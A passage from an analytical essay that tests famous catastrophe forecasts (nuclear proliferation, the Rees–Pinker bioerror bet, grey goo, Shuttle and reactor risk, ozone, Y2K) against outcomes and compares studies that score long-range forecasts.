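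The experts did worse on the number of new nuclear states, and their error grew with the length of the forecast. Their median answers were two new states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The true number was at most one for all three periods. North Korea claimed to have the bomb in February 2005 and first tested one in 2006, so it may not count as new. Only 3 of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two.

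In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress warned in its report *World at Risk* that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. No mass-casualty attack of that kind followed. In 2013 several people in the United States received letters containing the poison ricin. Nobody died, but the letters might count as "use" under a loose reading of the forecast.

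Arms Control Wonk (2007) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin as putting the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he allowed that it might be 10%. The post's writer points out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and would have put the annual risk at 2%. The chance of nineteen years without such an explosion since then would be about 1% if the annual risk had stayed at 20%, and 68% if it had stayed at 2%. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, notes that estimates of the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism differ widely.

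Yusuf thinks that forecasts of nuclear terrorism again confused capacity with intent. He also shows that pessimism rose after each shock: the Chinese test of 1964, the Indian test of 1974, and the 2003 exposure of a nuclear black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Before 2003, most analysts expected terrorists to have great difficulty getting and delivering even a crude bomb. In 1975 the CIA argued that any group organized enough to get a nuclear weapon would care about public opinion and would use the weapon mainly to bargain. That reasoning looked weaker after 2001, but the CIA's modest estimate of the danger has held up.

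Prevention may also have helped. By 2005, an American programme that Lugar co-founded had helped destroy 6,624 former Soviet nuclear warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Such work makes theft harder, but it doesn't prove that theft would otherwise have led to an attack. The experts also knew about the programme when they gave their estimates. Further security work after 2005 could have lowered the risk below what they expected, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

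### The Rees–Pinker bet

The British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, according to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*. The stake was $400. In an article quoted in Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*, Rees says he first wrote about these dangers in 2002 and found that some better-informed colleagues were more worried than he was.

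Pinker argued from the base rate. The worst successful attacks he knew of were a cult's food poisoning, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five. An anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66. He added that few people want senseless destruction, or there would be many more bombings and shootings. This is a good argument about terrorism but a weaker one about accidents, because some virologists suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial started the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed hundreds of thousands of people.

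Covid-19 easily met the size condition, because the bet counted people who needed hospital treatment as casualties. The winner depends on how the pandemic began. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which would count as "bioerror", and Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals. Early in 2020, Tamay noted in a question written for the forecasting site Metaculus that most cases had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. In 2025 the CIA leaned toward a laboratory origin, with low confidence, while an advisory group to the World Health Organization thought the available evidence favoured animals but could not rule out a laboratory.

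UnHerd reported that the bet was still unsettled about half a year after its deadline. If nobody ever establishes the pandemic's origin, Pinker would naturally win, because Rees needs proof of a human cause. That win would show only that Rees had not proved his case. The writer in The Spectator expected that Rees would have to pay, but thought Pinker would be the wrong winner. Someone who thinks a laboratory accident is 40% likely should give Rees's prediction a 40% chance of being right, whoever gets the money.

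If the origin was natural, Rees was wrong about the cause but right that a new disease could spread through a connected world faster than governments could contain it.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines too small to see that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if their raw materials lasted. He warned that tough self-copying machines able to feed on living things could destroy the biosphere, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

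Drexler gave no date or probability for grey goo. He described what could happen if engineers built self-replicating machines carelessly, so his scenario is not a failed forecast just because it hasn't happened. The doubling calculation holds only while supplies last. Bacteria can double every twenty minutes in a laboratory, but in nature they run short of food and other organisms eat them. Bacteria show that microscopic replicators are possible, and also that replication alone doesn't consume the world.

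By 2004 Drexler regretted the term "grey goo", according to an opinion column on TechCentral.ie. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that manufacturing with nanomachines doesn't require free-living replicators. A small factory could hold its machines in place and depend on special materials and outside power. It could even make the parts for another factory, but its machines couldn't escape and survive in the wild. Drexler and Phoenix still thought someone could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it, and they wanted a ban on building one. They considered new weapons a more pressing concern.

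Their argument shows that grey goo is an unnecessary risk, not that it is impossible. Safety therefore depends on people continuing to choose the other design, and a malicious or reckless builder might not. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's atom-by-atom assemblers could not work, but Drexler disputed this. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded in 2004 that the scenario was too distant to concern regulators. Nobody has built either the replicators or the factories, so these claims remain untested.

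### The assumptions compared

The last column marks cases where people disagree about why the forecast missed, or whether it missed at all.

| Forecast | Deadline | Stated probability | Outcome | Assumption behind the error | Cause disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960: some bombs go off without arms limits | 1970 | Certainty | No nuclear attack | Fixed behaviour: leaders would not become more careful | Yes: luck is a rival explanation |
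| Kennedy, 1963: 15 to 25 nuclear powers | 1970s | None | Seven by 1975 | Capacity implies intent | Partly: treaties may have helped after 1970 |
| McNamara, 1963: at least eight new nuclear powers | 1973 | None | Two | Cheaper bombs would bring more buyers | No |
| Beaton, 1966: 32 nuclear states | 1995 | None | Eight | Capacity implies intent, and one bomb leads to others | Partly, as for Kennedy |
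| Morgenthau, 1979: nuclear war | None | Near-certainty | None so far | Fixed behaviour | Yes: luck again |
| Drexler, 1986: runaway replicators | None | None | Nobody has built one | Fixed technology: useful nanomachines would be free-living | Yes: some call them impossible, others unnecessary |
| Lugar survey, 2005: nuclear attack | 2015 | 20% (median) | None | Perhaps capacity implies intent | Yes: 20% may have been reasonable |
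| Lugar survey, 2005: six new nuclear states (median) | 2025 | None | One at most | Capacity implies intent, and one bomb leads to others | Partly: pressure and treaties may have helped |
| *World at Risk*, 2008: terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Over 50% | No mass-casualty attack | Capacity implies intent | Yes: prevention may have helped |
| Rees, 2017: a million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | Start by end of 2020 | None | Covid-19, origin unproven | None established | Yes: it may have been right |

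## Which warnings came true, and which prevented the harm they described?

Most of the forecasts described so far are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often warnings fail. A fairer count would start with warnings chosen without knowing how they would turn out, or at least check whether the alleged failures were real. Researchers have tried both, mostly with warnings about health and the environment.

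### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. Their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The editors of an earlier volume, which covered only warnings that governments ignored, had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Four works, most of them by critics of regulation, supplied the majority of the cases.

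They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk was not real. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for individual journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
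|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a leaf disease returned.

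In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. According to one theory, big flu epidemics came roughly every eleven years, and according to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy. Both implied that an epidemic was due soon. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000. The epidemic never came. Two studies had already suggested that the virus was mild, but Hansen and Tickner still consider the decision defensible, given how many people a real pandemic could have killed.

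Four in 88 underestimates how often alarms are false, because a warning can be false even if regulators ignore it. Large studies found no link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, yet Hansen and Tickner leave that case out of their four false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. If all eleven warnings that regulators ignored were false, there would be 15 false alarms against 28 real risks, or 35%. That share is too high, since at least one of the eleven, about a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, was well founded. If half of the 32 uncertain cases were also false and the other half real, the share would rise to 41%.

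Some of the 28 "real" risks are also doubtful. Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution, conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the underlying analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that its criteria could classify even non-existent risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, a classification many food scientists would dispute. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

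The selection of cases has the opposite effect. Every case was one that somebody had called a false alarm, so warnings that nobody now disputes, such as the one about thalidomide, never entered the sample. Even among these alleged false alarms, some are well-established dangers, including the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But counting such cases cannot show how often warnings in general are false alarms.

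The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had compiled by 1977. Lawless chose them because they were controversial, and scientists later changed their verdicts on many of them. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 (42%) false. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized institution than from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

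So perhaps two in five of these controversial warnings were false, though 31 cases allow only a rough estimate. Most were about products already in use, whose effects scientists could study in laboratories or patient records. Forecasts of disasters decades away are harder to check, and there is no reason to expect the same share of them to be false.

### Reassuring estimates that failed

Lists of false alarms also leave out estimates that made a danger look too small. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman examined one such estimate in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years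 and expected to lose only one.

Records of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

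NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68 flights. If the true risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights was 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, that chance was about one in a million.

The managers assumed that past success proved the design safe. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that NASA had not designed the rings to erode at all. Any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint, so they couldn't rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. The 24 successful flights before Challenger didn't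 support the managers' figure either, because even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed.

Each joint had a second ring as a backup, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both. A backup gives much less protection when one cause can disable both it and the main part, and this problem also affects estimates of nuclear reactor risk.

By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without melting any fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, therefore had to calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts. Its team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, drew "event trees" that started with a fault such as a broken pipe and followed what would happen as each safety system worked or failed.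 The team then used "fault trees" to estimate the chance that each system would fail, based on data about pumps, valves and human error. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core gave a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year, or an average of one meltdown every 200 years for 100 reactors.

According to the NRC historian's account in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the study's first sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission, promoted nuclear power and hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis later praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC disowned the summary in early 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's estimate implied less than a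 2% chance of a meltdown by then, even if 100 reactors had been running since it came out.

Several researchers have since compared such estimates with worldwide experience. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counted three core-damage events, or five if the three reactors at Fukushima are counted separately. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a rate from all past core-melt accidents, and Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counted ten such accidents through 2021.

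| Source | Events and experience | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Prediction for American water-cooled reactors | 20,000 |
| Sornette and colleagues | 3 to 5 events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Statistical estimate | 3,704 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 events in more than 19,000 reactor-years | 1,900 |

Worldwide, cores have melted four to ten times as often as the 1975 figure implies. But Rasmussen's team estimated the risk only for American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design. American commercial reactors have had one meltdown in about 4,500 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one in that time was about 20%, so the American record alone doesn't refute it. That record also includes decades of improvements the industry made after Three Mile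 Island. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with the experience of American and foreign reactors, including Navy reactors in one comparison, and argued that the estimate could not be too low. That conclusion was premature, since Chernobyl and Fukushima had not yet happened.

The study relied on identifying nearly every important path to a meltdown and treated failures as mostly independent. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a flood also disables both pumps once in 1,000 times, they fail together about eleven times as often. Making each pump more reliable would not prevent the flood from disabling both. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted.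 Sornette and colleagues criticize standard safety analyses for treating each reactor as a closed system and neglecting cascades, in which one failure sets off others.

The 1975 study was less careless than this may suggest. It considered earthquakes and floods and included operator errors, although Hansen and Tickner say it ignored human error. According to the NRC's historian, it even identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes, the causes of the accident at Three Mile Island, as significant contributors to the risk. But the team also said they were unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk, and their data could not support that confidence. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that specialists in the method blame the gap between prediction and experience on readers who ignore the limits of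 each study. Many studies, for example, cover only faults that start inside the plant. That is a reasonable defence of the method, though the public usually hears one number for the whole risk.

Experience can also make reactors look safer than they are. Wheatley and colleagues studied 174 nuclear accidents and found that costly ones became rarer, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. After about 1980 the typical costly accident also did less damage, but the worst ones became more extreme. Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174. A long run of cheap accidents is therefore weak evidence that the average cost is low. Rose and Sweeting looked only at how often accidents happened and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from them.

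### How to recognize a prevented disaster

A warning of a disaster that never came deserves to count as self-defeating, instead of false, if it passes three tests:

- There is evidence for the mechanism of harm that doesn't depend on whether the disaster came.
- A comparison with people who did not act, or a model of what would have happened without action, shows that the harm would have been much worse.
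- People visibly responded to the warning, early enough and on a large enough scale to make that difference.

Crookes's warning about nitrogen does well on the first test but may not meet the third, because chemists were already working on the problem. Warnings about the ozone layer and the "millennium bug" in computers led to much clearer responses.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, high above the weather, and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were a threat to it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upward until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms:

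Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂  
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The chemistry of ozone loss was easier to establish than the amount. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered that to between 2% and 4%. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Someone in 1984 could reasonably have thought the warning was turning into a false alarm.

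Then in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% each spring compared with the 1960s and early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because modellers had left out reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere. The ozone warning was too mild in this respect. In 1987 research aircraft found that ozone over Antarctica was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, was most plentiful. This is strong evidence for the mechanism that doesn't depend on any forecast of later damage.

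In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They soon strengthened it to require rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in the mid-1990s and has fallen since. When the level of one CFC began to fall more slowly after 2012, researchers traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, where factories appeared to be making or using it illegally. Emissions dropped again after the findings became public, which shows how closely the amount of gas in the air follows production.

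Researchers need models to estimate what would have happened if the world had kept using CFCs. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. At the 2065 level, the summer sun at middle latitudes would burn skin more than twice as fast.

That simulation makes two mistakes common in failed disaster forecasts. It extends an exponential trend for decades, and it assumes that nobody would respond even after half the ozone had gone. The true loss without the treaty would surely have been smaller, because governments or firms would have acted later. But the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly fifty to a hundred years, so even constant production would have kept raising chlorine levels for decades. Waiting for worse damage before acting would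 have made much of that damage unavoidable. It is therefore much more certain that the treaty reduced ozone loss than by how much. The same caution applies to a United Nations estimate, cited in slides by Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

The ozone warning passes all three tests. Hansen and Tickner included it in their list of 88 alleged false alarms because an American book had dismissed it in 1994, but they classified it as a real risk.

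### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they could mistake "00" for 1900. A program that used those two digits to calculate ages would give someone born in 1960 an age of minus 60. Programmers could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, so the mechanism was never in doubt, but people disagreed about how much damage it would do. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Others expected power cuts, failed banks and grounded aircraft.

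Many governments and companies spent heavily to fix the Y2K bug. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, roughly 1% of a year's national output. Italy, South Korea and Russia started later and did much less, and estimates of Russian spending were only a few hundred million dollars. Neither group suffered a serious breakdown on 1 January 2000. Some of the best-known failures happened in countries that had prepared heavily. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and in England a hospital computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

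Sceptics think these results show that most of the money was wasted, as the Australian economist John Quiggin argued a few years later. They think most users could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Evidence from the United States also supports them. An estimated 1.5 million small businesses there had done nothing to prepare, but on the first working day of 2000 the government's Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly as many as on a normal day.

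Defenders of the spending reply that the lightly prepared countries are a poor comparison group. Russia depended less on computers and could use software that American and European firms had already paid to fix. Late starters could also concentrate on the few systems that mattered most. If the big suppliers had done nothing, Italy and Korea might have had much worse problems in January. This argument works better for countries than for small American firms, which depended on computers but could work by hand for a few days while they repaired a faulty till or payroll program.

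The case that warnings about the Y2K bug prevented harm is strongest for large banks, telephone companies and government agencies. They ran millions of lines of their own code, which no outside supplier would have repaired for them. Their programmers fixed a great many date errors before 2000, some of which would have corrupted accounts and payments. But almost all of these organizations prepared, so there is no unprepared group to compare them with.

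The narrower warning, that many large systems would fail without repairs, therefore passes the first and third tests but lacks a good comparison for the second. The forecast of widespread collapse does worse, because it depended on failures spreading from one system to the next faster than people could repair them, and the places that prepared least provided no evidence of this.

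## How accurate are long-range forecasts in general?

Famous cases can support almost any opinion of forecasters, because they include failures such as Ehrlich's predicted famines and successes such as the warnings about the ozone layer. A fairer test is to score a large set of forecasts, including dull ones, by one rule. Several researchers have tried this, and their results differ so much that the scoring rules deserve as much attention as the scores.

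### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of long-range forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten or more years tend to be and how far a grantmaker should rely on them. He concluded that he could learn little from past forecasts, largely because of how people had made and recorded them.

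Many long-range forecasts were too vague to check. One forecaster wrote in 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true, but the decade in which it did depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers who tried to check this found figures only for other years and had to guess.

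Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so researchers can't check their calibration. Researchers also usually can't tell how hard the forecasts were, and anyone can score well with easy ones, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To measure skill, researchers need a baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people from the same year, and they seldom have either.

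Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since even the best-known exercises had no plan to check the results. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely look back at their own work. Even if one method has a better record, the people who used it may have been better informed or picked easier questions, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random.

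The last problem Muehlhauser lists is that past forecasts may not be relevant to his colleagues' forecasts. Unlike most past forecasters, his colleagues had studied the research on forecasting, and many had practised calibration. But they wrote their questions quickly and often imprecisely. He could not say which difference mattered more. His list therefore supports neither the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless nor the view that it works.

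### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) examines that list.

Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the authors were thinking. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their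 worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

That pass mark was strict. If seven experts gave a forecast a 2 ("a good prediction") and the eighth gave it a 3 ("not yet"), the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. A majority vote might have passed more of the forecasts.

Kahn and Wiener did much worse on confidence than on content. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They also listed 25 less likely possibilities, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to chances between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 more than 83%. If they gave each a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was

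0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering "50%". Even on the kindest reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which a "great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%, the score would be about 0.29.

About 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, medicine and aerospace. Albright asks whether computing was easier to predict because of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. One list by two authors isn't enough evidence to tell, but others have found a similar pattern.

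### Method and horizon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of about 300 technology forecasts predicted their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the reason is not clear from the data.

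The same team later enlarged the sample. They found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of long-range forecasts alone. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, and verified 435. She removed twelve outliers, leaving 423 forecasts about economics, population, energy, the environment, natural resources and technology. Forecasts from trends were more accurate than expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. All the methods were more accurate than an uninformed guess, and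 forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten.

This seems to contradict the earlier study, but the two studies addressed different questions. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper on whether anyone can predictably influence the far future, quotes Fye and colleagues as finding statistical evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess. Mullins included no forecasts shorter than ten years, so she could not test whether short-range forecasts are better.

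Her scoring rule also allowed larger errors for more distant dates. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. If errors grow in proportion to the time span, forecasts of every length will succeed equally often. Her result therefore suggests that errors grow no faster than the time span, which is a weaker claim than that the time span doesn't affect accuracy.

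Both teams found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. This finding covers only forecasts that eventually came true, because a timing error can't be measured until the event happens. It leaves out forecasts of human hibernation, for example, which hasn't happened. The finding therefore doesn't refute the usual charge that futurists expect everything too soon.

The comparisons with guessing also need some caution. If a question has three possible answers, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. But a random guess about hibernation by 2000 has no natural success rate to use as a baseline, so researchers have to invent one. Muehlhauser finds neither study's baselines convincing.

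### Weapons, borders and the bomb

In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti published an assessment of forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They had experts compare the forecasts with the technology armies were using, and judged the overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. Forecasts about information technology have therefore done better in three collections, scored by different people. But these forecasters had often written about technology already in development, and armies take decades to replace equipment, so their task was probably easier than Kahn and Wiener's.

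Philip Tetlock's work avoids more of these problems than any other. From the 1980s he asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions with fixed answers, over periods of 1 to 25 years. His 2005 book covered mostly forecasts of up to five years, because few of the longer ones had come due. He later wrote that nobody could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious, and that his experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance by five years. Tarsney points out that it was still significantly above chance. A five-year result is also weak support for a claim about ten years.

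In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues published results for longer forecasts, which were made in 1988 and 1997 and looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but did no better on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders.

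This is probably the best evidence that expert knowledge can still help 25 years ahead, but the choice of topics limits it. Tetlock's team deliberately picked variables that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. If 5 out of 100 borders change, someone who answers "0%" for all of them earns a Brier score of 0.05, and someone who correctly answers "5%" for all of them earns 0.0475. Both scores are close to a perfect 0, but neither person knows which borders will change. A better test on such questions is whether experts give higher probabilities to the cases where something happens. The specialists had some ability to do this on nuclear weapons.

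### Why the success rates cannot be pooled

The table shows why it would be meaningless to average these studies into a single figure, such as "half of all long-range forecasts come true".

| Study | Forecasts | Measure of success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Average expert rating of 2 or lower | About 45% accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Event happened, and near the predicted date | Quantitative methods and short horizons did best |
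| Mullins | 423 in six fields, ten years or more | Timing error within 30% of the horizon | Every method beat an uninformed guess |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, from the 1990s for 2020 | Expert assessment | Accuracy quite high |
| Tetlock and colleagues | Nuclear spread and borders, 5 to 25 years | Accuracy of probabilities | Specialists did better on nuclear spread only |

Suppose a forecaster in 1967 predicted that an invention would arrive in 2000, and it arrived in 2008. Albright's panel, judging around 2002, would have marked the forecast "not yet", and it would have counted as a failure. Mullins's rule allows the forecast to miss by 9.9 years, so it would count as a success. The same forecast can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on who scores it and when.

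Small differences in wording matter just as much. Mullins explains that a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 would count as correct, because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be common by then would not. Two forecasters who imagined the same future would therefore get different scores if one wrote "exist" and the other wrote "are common".

The samples also leave out different kinds of forecasts. Mullins could verify only 57% of her usable forecasts, and these were probably about things that governments count, such as people and crops, which tend to follow smooth trends. Four of the five studies started from published forecasts that researchers could still find decades later, which excludes most of what people expected at the time. Tetlock collected his forecasts directly from experts, but only on questions he had chosen.

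### Are futurists' records fine or terrible?

In 2022 two writers reviewed the records of well-known futurists and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, paid researchers to score old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov's record looked impressive, Heinlein's terrible and Clarke's somewhere in between, and he summed up futurists' record as "fine". The software engineer Dan Luu scored people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that everyone he scored had done badly. He rated the business writer Patrick Dixon 10% accurate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Others on the list, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly been too vague to score.

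They chose different people, which accounts for some of the disagreement, but how strictly predictions are scored also matters. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claimed that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", having missed by a year or two, or 86% in total. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. The near misses explain only 8 points of that gap, so the rest must come from different ideas of what makes a prediction correct. Karnofsky's researchers faced the same difficulty. For example, readers of his essay argued about whether Heinlein had meant that ordinary people would travel in space when he wrote about retiring to the Moon.

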